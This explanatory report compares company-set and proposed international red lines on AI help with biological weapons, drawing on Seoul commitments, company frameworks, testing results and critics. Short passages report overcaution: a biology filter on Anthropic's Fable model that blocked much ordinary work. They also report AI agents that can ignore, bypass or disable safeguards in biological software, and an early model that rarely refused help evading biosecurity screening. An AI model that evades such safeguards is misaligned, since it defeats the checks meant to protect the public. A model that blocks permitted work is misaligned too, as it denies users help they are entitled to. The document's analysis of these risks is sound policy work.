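# Where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind stand on company-set and international biological red lines for AI

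## The Seoul promises on intolerable risk, May 2024 to early 2025

AI models that can explain biology are useful to students, doctors and drug developers, but some of the same knowledge could help a person make a biological weapon. At present, the companies that build the most capable models mostly decide how much of that help a model may give. They include Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Governments have banned biological weapons by treaty, but they have not agreed how capable a model may become in biology. The companies' own limits took roughly their present form at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen developers promised to state in advance what level of risk they would find intolerable.

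People in this debate often confuse four terms. A *threshold* is a level of capability or risk, set in advance, at which a developer must assess further, add safeguards or stop. For example, a company might write that it will sell a model able to guide an untrained person towards a biological weapon only with extra protections. A *red line* is a limit that nobody may cross whatever the benefit, so it matters who sets it and who enforces it. A company sets and enforces its own when it makes its model refuse every request for help with a biological weapon, whatever reason the user gives. A *use ban* is an agreement not to use AI to develop biological weapons. States would make one by agreeing that none of their military laboratories may use AI in a weapons programme, and the models would stay legal. A *capability limit* forbids building or releasing a model able to give a stated level of help,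 whoever uses it. A regulator would apply one by refusing to license such a model even if its only customers were vaccine makers. A capability limit can take an AI company's product off the market, while a use ban costs the company almost nothing.

### What existing law covers

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 comes closest to a use ban, though its drafters were not thinking of AI. Member states may not develop, make, acquire, transfer or stockpile biological or toxin weapons, and in effect they may not use them either. The BWC has 189 member states, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs page *Biological Weapons Convention*. The treaty binds those states directly, but it reaches companies and terrorist groups only through national law. Each member must prohibit the same acts on its own territory, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative explains.

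The BWC has no inspectors because its members could not agree on what inspectors should see. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have had an international organisation regularly visit declared biological facilities and investigate suspect ones. They disagreed over export controls and the scope of the visits, according to the encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*, and large parts of the draft were still in dispute in early 2001. The United States rejected the text that July, and the talks collapsed. Members now exchange information through confidence-building measures. A state that suspects a breach can ask the UN Security Council to investigate (United Nations, 2025), but any of the Council's five permanent members can veto the request.

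In 2004 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which bars every UN member, including those outside the BWC, from supporting non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Every member must also pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire or use these weapons. The resolution therefore applies to a lone individual through the criminal law of the country where that person works. Neither the BWC nor the resolution limits the capabilities of commercial AI models.

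### The Beijing proposal of March 2024

Two months before Seoul, a group of scientists proposed a limit of that kind. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. Twenty-four experts signed the resulting statement, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao and the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, according to *AI Safety in China #13*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based social enterprise Concordia AI.

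The weapons clause of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets a capability limit by ruling out any AI system that would "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". It also rules out systems that violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions, a limit that is harder to interpret because only states can violate a treaty.

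The signatories proposed that governments register models and training runs above certain levels of capability or computing power. National regulators would adopt globally aligned requirements, and a country's access to world markets would depend on an international audit of its rules. Developers would have the burden of proving that their systems would not cross the line. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the scientists took the proposal to senior Chinese officials the next day, and the officials were enthusiastic. A later IDAIS declaration, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, again put the burden on developers, who would have to satisfy their domestic authorities. But the Beijing text gave no test for "substantially", and its signatories could not bind a government or a company.

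### The company commitments, clause by clause

The Seoul summit of 21 and 22 May 2024 began with the companies instead. A few developers had been publishing safety frameworks, meaning policies on thresholds and responses, since September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. On the first day, the summit's hosts, Britain and South Korea, announced that sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East had agreed to publish them too. The agreement, published by the two governments as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is voluntary and has eight numbered clauses. It covers only "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

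Under clause I, companies assess the risks of a model before they deploy it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They consider what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work.

In Clause II, the central part of the document, companies promise to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to monitor how close a model is to reaching them. They also promise to explain how they chose the thresholds and to give specific examples of situations that would pose intolerable risk.

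In Clause III, the companies promise to describe the mitigations that will keep risk within the thresholds, such as changing the model's behaviour and better securing its weights. The weights are the numerical values a thief would need to run the model.

If a model reaches a threshold, Clause IV lets companies continue "only if they assess" that the risk left after mitigation would be below the threshold. If no mitigation can achieve that, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

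Under the remaining clauses, companies promise to keep investing in their ability to do all this (V) and to assign people and resources to it (VI). They also promise to report publicly on how they are carrying out the commitments, except where publication would raise risk or give away disproportionately sensitive commercial information (VII). They must explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments and academics take part in assessing risk and checking adherence (VIII). Under the preamble, each company would publish its safety framework by the next summit, in France.

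The list is substantial, and clause IV goes further than most voluntary industry codes, but the word "biological" does not appear in the text. A company could satisfy clause II by setting its threshold at help for beginners with known agents or much higher, at help for experts with new ones.

The companies may also choose whether to base a threshold on a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the state of the safeguards or the deployment setting. A limit on how much the yearly chance of a catastrophe may rise is closer to what people care about, but a limit on capabilities is far easier to test. If two companies choose differently, their thresholds will be hard to compare.

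The text also leaves open what evidence is required. It specifies no test or pass mark, and companies consider the findings of outside evaluators "as appropriate". The companies also do the judging themselves, since "they" in clause IV refers to the companies.

Home governments, those of the countries where the companies are headquartered, have a supporting role. They may offer evaluation results, give input on thresholds and receive details withheld from the public, each qualified by the phrase "as appropriate". No government approves a threshold or can veto a release. Clause II says thresholds should align with international agreements to which the home government is a party, which include the BWC. But the BWC does not specify a permitted level of AI assistance, so aligning with it does little to determine where a threshold should be.

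Companies may also revise their approach as the science develops, provided they publish the change and their reasons. A company whose model reaches its threshold could therefore move the threshold, explain why, and arguably still keep its promise.

This looseness was defensible in 2024. Methods for measuring biological uplift, the extra ability a person gains from a model, were young, and a number fixed by sixteen companies and two governments might have been wrong. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield praised the flexibility in the UK government's press release announcing the deal, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Others quoted there treated the commitments as a first step. Bengio said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, thought international agreement on red lines was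 vital. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told the summit that the world urgently needed consensus on "risks that may be intolerable to the international community", whereas the companies' commitments let each signatory decide for itself what is intolerable.

### The ministers' separate promise

On the second day governments made their own promise, signed by twenty-seven countries and the European Union according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China did not sign, although the Chinese developer Zhipu had signed the company text the day before. The home governments of all the other signatory companies took part.

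Unlike the company text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) explicitly addresses chemical and biological weapons. Ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using them. They affirmed the importance of acting consistently with the BWC and Resolution 1540. They also planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds at which risk would be severe without appropriate mitigation.

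The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as countries agreeing "for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The statement itself is weaker, as ministers only "plan to collaborate", with "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit. They promised no agreed number and no rule for what would follow a breach, and they called the risk "severe", which does not commit anyone to refusing it. Still, this was the only place in the Seoul documents where governments took on any part of setting the threshold for biological weapons.

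### What companies and governments delivered

MLex (2025) reported on 7 February that four more companies had joined just before the deadline: Nvidia, Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. The Paris summit opened three days later.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the original sixteen companies that month. Ten had not publicly fulfilled all parts of the promise. Six companies received an F, and Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, drew on the Midas Project's tracker and divided the ten into four that had partly complied and six that had fallen short.

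The number of published frameworks rose quickly and then stopped rising. METR (2025) listed twelve in March 2025, with xAI's still a draft, and METR listed the same twelve companies in December. The following tally for all twenty signatories combines those counts with the list of companies that lagged behind in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| Signatories | Published a framework | Published something narrower | Published none |
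|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | 10: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | 2: IBM, Samsung | 4: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |
| Later 4 | 2: Magic, Nvidia | 0 | 2: MiniMax, 01.AI |

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, is a more recent check but covers only seven of the twenty signatories. Based on evidence up to 3 June 2026, it reports that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework two years after signing.

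Publishing a framework is also easier than fulfilling the rest of the promise. Eleven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared name biological weapons or a category that includes them; Cohere's is the exception. Nine set capability thresholds, nine contain conditions for halting deployment and eight contain conditions for halting development. Clause IV covers both kinds of halt, but only six companies had written conditions for both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. The Future of Life Institute judged in mid-2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a separate assessment of the twelve, found many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether they had been kept. A company that copied the best practice of every competitor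 would have scored 54 percent in that assessment, three times the median.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese developers joined a parallel, domestic set of AI Safety Commitments, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). They included DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul text. The American and Chinese governments had meanwhile made little progress on a bilateral agreement.

Governments delivered less than the companies did. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute observed that speakers in Paris emphasised the benefits of AI over its risks. The summit's closing declaration contained no risk thresholds, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it. On the public record, the ministers' plan has still not led to a shared threshold for biological assistance. Part of the difficulty may be technical. The experts polled for the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) disagreed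 on how to set different thresholds and on what companies should do after a breach.

Lawmakers have turned parts of the voluntary promise into duties. California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Companies may sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to defining measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. The passages METR reproduces from both documents show that the developer still chooses the thresholds.

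## Company thresholds and the Frontier Model Forum's common line, 2025 to 2026

The Seoul commitments left each company to choose its own threshold, and for biology the largest developers chose nearly the same one. In its *Issue Brief* on biosafety thresholds (May 2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compared the wording used by six of its members: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. According to the brief, all six set the threshold at roughly the same point, where a model would significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources they could use. The Forum calls this the "non-expert uplift" threshold and describes it as an emerging consensus among AI companies and biosafety specialists.

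### Why the companies chose capability

The Forum describes four ways to draw such a line. A *risk threshold* puts a number on the harm a company will accept, such as the yearly chance of an attack that kills a thousand people, but nobody can estimate such chances reliably. A *compute threshold* caps the computing power used to train a model. It is easy to check, but more computing power does not always make a model more dangerous. An *outcome-based threshold* is based on how much a model would contribute to a given scenario, such as a non-expert making a weapon with a chatbot's help. Realistic scenarios are hard to write and harder to test. A *capability threshold* is based on something the model can do. Most companies chose this kind, which is easier to test than a risk threshold and a better guide to danger than computing power.

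The Forum wants companies to use the shared threshold mainly to decide whether to assess the risk further or add safeguards, because information alone may not get a person past practical obstacles such as finding a laboratory and dangerous materials. The companies' consensus is less strict than the Beijing scientists' proposal, which would have prohibited a model at that level.

### What the consensus leaves open

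All the companies qualify uplift with a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and none of these words has an agreed meaning. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers must use their own judgement and that this makes companies hard to compare. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises OpenAI's wording for leaving it unclear whether it means enabling 0.01 percent of novices or all of them.

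The companies also measure uplift against different baselines. In May 2025 Anthropic used the online resources of 2023 and OpenAI used the tools of 2021, while Amazon and Meta used whatever was publicly available at the time of the test.

The choice of baseline can decide whether a company adds safeguards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 percent of novices succeed at a test task with the tools of 2021, 10 percent with the tools of 2023, 25 percent with today's tools and 30 percent with a new model. The success rate with the new model is six times the 2021 rate, three times the 2023 rate and 1.2 times today's rate. A company that counted a doubling as significant would add safeguards if it used the 2021 or 2023 baseline, but not if it used today's.

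A current baseline can hide a steady rise in danger. If ten models in a row each raise novices' success rate by a factor of 1.2, it goes from 5 percent to about 31 percent, though no single release looks significant. A fixed baseline year prevents this but becomes less informative as it recedes. If a new model raises the success rate from 25 percent to 30, withholding it would only bring the rate back to 25, because novices would still have all the other tools released since the baseline year. The Forum treats the right baseline as an open question. A fixed one seems better for deciding whether society has a problem, and a current one for deciding how much a single company can do about it.

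The companies also do not agree on how much evidence is enough to show that a model has reached the threshold. The Forum recommends combining several kinds, since one test will rarely be conclusive. Benchmarks measure what a model knows, biosafety specialists can probe it for dangerous answers, and uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who do not. The Forum lists signs that a model may have reached the threshold, such as expert-level scientific reasoning and the ability to run biological research by itself, but it does not say which combination would prove that it has.

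The only threshold all the companies agree on is for AI help to low-skilled actors. Several also have one for help to trained biologists, who might make something more harmful.

### The three companies' wording

The table below draws on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, in effect since July 2026, and OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*. Google DeepMind's row starts from the wording in the Forum's May 2025 list. "CB-1" and "CB-2" are Anthropic's labels for its two chemical and biological thresholds.

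| Threshold | Actor | Kind of help | Baseline | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Significant help to create or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | None stated | Keep the "ASL-3" safeguards or stronger ones |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Replaces the rare specialists needed to develop a novel weapon | The best AI models of 2023 | Safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3, over more uses; advice to policymakers |
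| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningful help to create known threats | Tools of 2021 | No deployment until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or the model acting without people | Helps create a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process itself | None stated | Safeguards during development too |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with few resources (low to medium since September 2025) | Significant help that substantially raises their ability to cause mass casualties | None stated | An internal body must approve the safety case before general release |

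Anthropic's novice threshold has become less detailed since the Forum listed it. In May 2025 the company compared an attacker with full access to the model to one with only 2023-level online resources. It assumed both had funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise. The current version still refers to "significant" help but no longer gives a baseline for comparison. A 2023 baseline now appears only in a footnote to the novel-weapons threshold.

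OpenAI made its main change in April 2025, shortly before the Forum's list appeared. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. The April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the release of models rated High if they have adequate safeguards, and OpenAI said it might release a model rated Critical if a rival had already released a similar one. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

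OpenAI's top risk level, Critical, does not prevent release either. In November 2026 the company launched two GPT-6.2 models that it rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). A Critical rating in biology presumably would not prevent release.

### Precautionary decisions in 2025

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reached or came near the novice threshold within about three months of the Forum's brief, but none had proof that a model had crossed it.

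Anthropic acted first, releasing Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) on 22 May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. In one of its trials, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63 percent, a 2.5-fold uplift. The ASL-3 safeguards include classifiers, separate models that screen what users ask and what Claude answers. They also include rewards for people who find ways around the classifiers, and tighter security for the model's weights.

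OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology in July and did the same with its GPT-5 thinking model in August. The company said it was taking a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' documents. Google DeepMind reported in August that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had set off an early-warning alert. The company sets these alerts below the threshold to give itself time to test further and add safeguards.

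These decisions reflect well on the companies. The evidence was weak, so each could have declared its model safe and skipped the precaution. But the companies gave up fairly little by taking it, since they still sold all these models.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

A pause would hurt a company far more. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective 24 February, ended that promise.

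Anthropic describes the reason as a collective action problem, since the danger to society depends on every developer's models. If one company paused while others continued with weaker protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Its policy now separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry.

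As in the baseline example, if novices can already get to 25 percent with other companies' models, pausing a model that gets them to 30 achieves little. But this argument is weakest for a company that is clearly ahead, because no other company's model can offer the same help. Anthropic partly accepts this, and still promises to delay if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and it needs to catch up with them.

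However, both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their ability to automate AI research. A model could cross both biological thresholds without triggering either promise. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, so the company would decide at the time.

Anthropic kept some unconditional commitments. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the company must maintain at least its ASL-3 protections at the biological thresholds, regardless of what its rivals do. Anthropic also publishes regular risk reports, in which it must state the absolute danger even if its own contribution to that danger is small. If it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees, must approve the report.

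### The novel-weapons threshold in 2026

By mid-2026 the companies treated the novice threshold as already crossed. Anthropic regarded its strongest models as having CB-1 capabilities, and OpenAI treated all three of its GPT-5.6 models as High in biology. It was harder to judge whether a model could help experts make something new.

Anthropic changed its wording for that level on 26 May 2026. The earlier version concerned help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the new version, a model must be able to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, so that a well-funded team of recent PhDs could, with its help, develop and use a weapon with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic called the change a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*.

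Two weeks later, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 (the safety document published with the model), Anthropic judged that the model fell short of CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. Under the earlier wording, that finding would have been hard to distinguish from crossing the threshold. The new wording may describe the danger better, but it is also harder to meet, and Anthropic adopted it just as its models were getting close.

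In September Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". The system card for Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from an exercise in which participants had 16 hours to complete a demanding research task with the model's help:

- In one scenario, which involved viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. In another, on rare earths, 14 of 16 said so.
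- Graders estimated that reproducing the work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days. The figure for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 8.4.
- No report had yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model often overestimated how new an idea was and misjudged which technical details mattered.

If 16 hours is two working days, the model saved more than six-sevenths of the time, but graders thought the work was unlikely to succeed. Whether that amounts to replacing a world-leading specialist is a matter of judgement. Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews these documents closely, agreed that the model had not crossed CB-2 but wanted to know what higher number would have changed the answer. Anthropic's policy does not give one, and the company says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

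OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) shows that the company tests for its two levels separately. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several newer, exploratory tests. In one, the model had to predict which hypotheses an experiment would support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In another, it carried out parts of a simulated laboratory workflow with harmless organisms. These tests are closer to real research than exam questions are, but OpenAI still has to decide what score would count as Critical.

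Outsiders can catch mistakes in this process. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received access to GPT-6.2 Astra three weeks before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found no distinct step change in biological capability, but it found that an early version, with its outer filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request in the test. Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault was in a backup layer. SecureBio could report the weakness, but OpenAI still decided whether to release the model.

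### How a company enforces its own line

Most users encounter a threshold decision as a filter. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company sells the same underlying model under two names. Fable is open to everyone and has strong biology safeguards. Mythos has looser safeguards, and biomedical research organisations must apply for access. Anthropic therefore still sells the capability, and its threshold determines who can use it and under what checks.

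Anthropic can also change how much its filter blocks. In August 2026 it cut the number of biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85 percent, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic wanted to stop blocking harmless requests, and the model still refused dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. The size of the cut suggests that the original filter had stopped a lot of ordinary biology. It also shows how much a company's line depends on settings that its threshold does not mention.

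### The Forum's later work

Two months after its brief on thresholds, the Frontier Model Forum published a second *Issue Brief* (2025), dated 30 July, which sorts safeguards into five groups by function. Developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, train it to refuse, detect and stop misuse, control who has access, or help governments and others build defences. The brief also separates measures inside the model from those in the surrounding product and those in society at large. Every member's safety framework mentioned refusal training and automatic monitoring of requests and answers. Several other measures, including identity checks on users, were still experimental or only proposed.

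The Forum said its list was "not intended to be prescriptive" and declined to recommend a best combination, because researchers were still learning how well each measure withstands attack. It also warned that one company's safeguards may become obsolete if another developer trains an equally capable model without any. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its promise to pause. To address this risk, the Forum proposed strengthening defences outside the AI companies.

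The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream* aims to develop "common approaches to capability and risk thresholds", but the Forum's briefs set no obligations or penalties for members. A law such as California's can require a member to follow its own framework, but the member can rewrite that framework.

The Frontier Model Forum's most recent brief, *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), addresses a problem that the 2025 consensus hardly touched. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, can now operate some of the specialised software that biologists use for design and analysis. This might let novices use the software with less skill and let experts do things they previously could not. The Forum says that either technology may look safer alone than the two are together, so a company that tests only its model could miss the danger. Safeguards inside the biological software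 may not help much, since recent experiments suggest that agents can ignore, bypass or disable them. The Forum wants evaluations to cover models and tools together, but each developer still decides whether to run them and what result would cross its threshold.

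## The outside case for international red lines, from September 2025

Many people outside the companies, and a few senior people inside them, want governments to draw these lines instead. On 22 September 2025 Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at a meeting of the UN General Assembly. Its organisers were the French Center for AI Safety, the policy nonprofit The Future Society, and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. Their press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), reported more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations as signatories. The totals have since passed 300 people and 90 organisations.

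### What the Global Call asked for

The call urges governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". It lists engineered pandemics first among the dangers, ahead of disinformation and mass unemployment, but does not specify what a biological red line should forbid.

One example on the campaign's website is that governments could prohibit the deployment of AI systems that "facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction". This is a capability limit, like the one the Beijing scientists proposed in 2024, but the Beijing text covered only systems that would help "substantially". Without that word, the ban could cover almost any model that is good at biology. It would apply only to deployment, so a company could still build such a model and keep it for its own use. The organisers do not endorse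 any particular line and would leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

Under the call, red lines should "build upon and enforce" voluntary corporate commitments and hold every advanced developer to shared thresholds. The website describes the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as early versions of such lines, and says their definitions still need to be harmonised and strengthened. National regulators would license advanced models and punish violations. An international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, could check compliance.

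Four senior employees of the three companies signed as individuals: Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI; Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist; Ian Goodfellow, a principal scientist at Google DeepMind; and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. The three chief executives did not sign, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*, and none of the three companies is on the list of organisations. The Chinese developer Z.ai is on that list, although by June 2026 it had not published the safety framework it promised at Seoul.

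### Where the deadline stands

By early December 2026 governments had reached no such agreement, and they will almost certainly miss the deadline. On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

The campaign's website had also described an easier target for the end of 2026. The General Assembly could pass a resolution inviting negotiations, or willing countries could start treaty talks themselves. The closest step so far may be a September 2026 statement in which the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

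When the campaign began, Transformer predicted that American opposition would probably stop it from changing policy. That prediction looks right so far. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government opposed any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

### Five criticisms of company thresholds

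The critics' case consists of several claims that are easy to run together, and some are stronger than others.

One argument for international red lines is that a company can rewrite its own threshold. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, write that companies face no consequence for rolling back their commitments, and they cite Anthropic's dropped promise to pause. Anthropic also reworded its novel-weapons threshold two weeks before judging that a new model fell short of it. Some revisions are improvements, and thresholds should change with new evidence, but a company that would profit from a looser threshold is a poor judge of whether to loosen it.

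The company also judges its own evidence. In *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026) makes this criticism of a voluntary accord that Trump and AI company leaders signed on 6 October 2026. He writes that the accord largely leaves companies to decide when a risk is serious enough to act on.

He contrasts this with an alert in 2023, when bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. American officials had agreed beforehand to treat sustained spread between people as the sign of an emergency. They compared data from nearby emergency rooms with earlier years, found no unexpected rise, and did not start a pandemic response. Had the virus been spreading, they would have needed to commit billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments within days.

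Panjabi wants similar triggers for AI, each paired with an action:

- If someone without advanced expertise uses AI to overcome laboratory problems that used to require an expert, the answer is independent testing of models before release.
- If someone orders a dangerous AI-generated DNA sequence, it is tools that mark and trace the output of biological design software.
- If AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires, it is wider screening by DNA suppliers and automated laboratories.

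The triggers are better than a word like "significant" because an outsider could observe them. The actions are less like the flu plan than they seem, because most of them would help officials notice a trigger and so need to be in place beforehand. Someone would still have to decide whether to take a model off the market.

Javaid Iqbal Sofi, a policy researcher at Virginia Tech, argues that the companies have built a private version of arms control that will not survive commercial pressure without outside oversight (Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering*). Sherwood-Randall and colleagues add that when a company pays for biosecurity safeguards, its rivals can avoid the expense. Competition did end Anthropic's promise to pause, but all three companies took precautions in 2025 without proof that they were necessary, so competition seems to threaten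 the expensive promises most.

Company thresholds also do not cover anyone else's models. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense points out in *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) that people can download open-source models, modify them and run them without company oversight. Specialised biological models are another gap. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite a review of about 370 of them by the research group Epoch AI, which found that fewer than 3 percent of the accompanying publications documented any safeguards. Many of these models may be harmless, so the figure does not measure the danger. The criticism is still hard to answer, because Anthropic's policy cannot make another developer's model safer.

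The last claim is that nobody outside the companies can enforce the line. Sofi compares the companies with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has 193 member states and legal powers of verification. Even that body cannot make a private company in San Francisco hand over its model evaluations. Biology has no equivalent body, and on 7 December Guterres reminded members of the BWC that their treaty provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). This criticism was almost entirely right in 2024, but it is less accurate now because some governments have passed laws.

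### What law and treaties could fix

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so each fine would be less than 0.2 percent of a company's annual revenue. New York's similar law takes effect in 2027. In the EU, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them against attack, assess their risks and report incidents.

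These laws give outsiders some power over the companies, but under SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, developers still set their own thresholds. Sofi would go further by requiring companies to submit their weapons-related evaluations to an expert outside body. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want Congress to authorise a federal body to define risk thresholds, test models and fine companies that don't comply. They propose the Center for AI Standards and Innovation for this role, which can currently assess models only if developers agree.

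The table compares what each kind of rule could do if its authors wrote it well.

| Weakness | Company rules | National law | International agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company can rewrite its threshold | Can promise to publish and explain changes | Cures this if a regulator sets the threshold | Cures this, but makes the line slow to update |
| The company judges its own evidence | Can invite outside testers | Cures this through compulsory independent testing | Can set common tests for all members |
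| Competition rewards leniency | Leave a strict company at a disadvantage | Cures this among companies selling in that country | Reduces it between member countries too |
| Other developers are not covered | Do nothing | Reaches developers under that country's jurisdiction | Reaches developers in all member countries |
| Nobody outside can enforce the line | Do nothing | Cures this if penalties are large enough | Depends on inspections and on members' own regulators |

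National law could therefore fix three of the five weaknesses, and American law would matter most, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's parent company are all American. An international agreement is needed mainly to deal with competition between countries and to cover developers whom no strict government can reach. Even under a perfect agreement, governments could forbid new releases of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, but could not recall the copies people already have.

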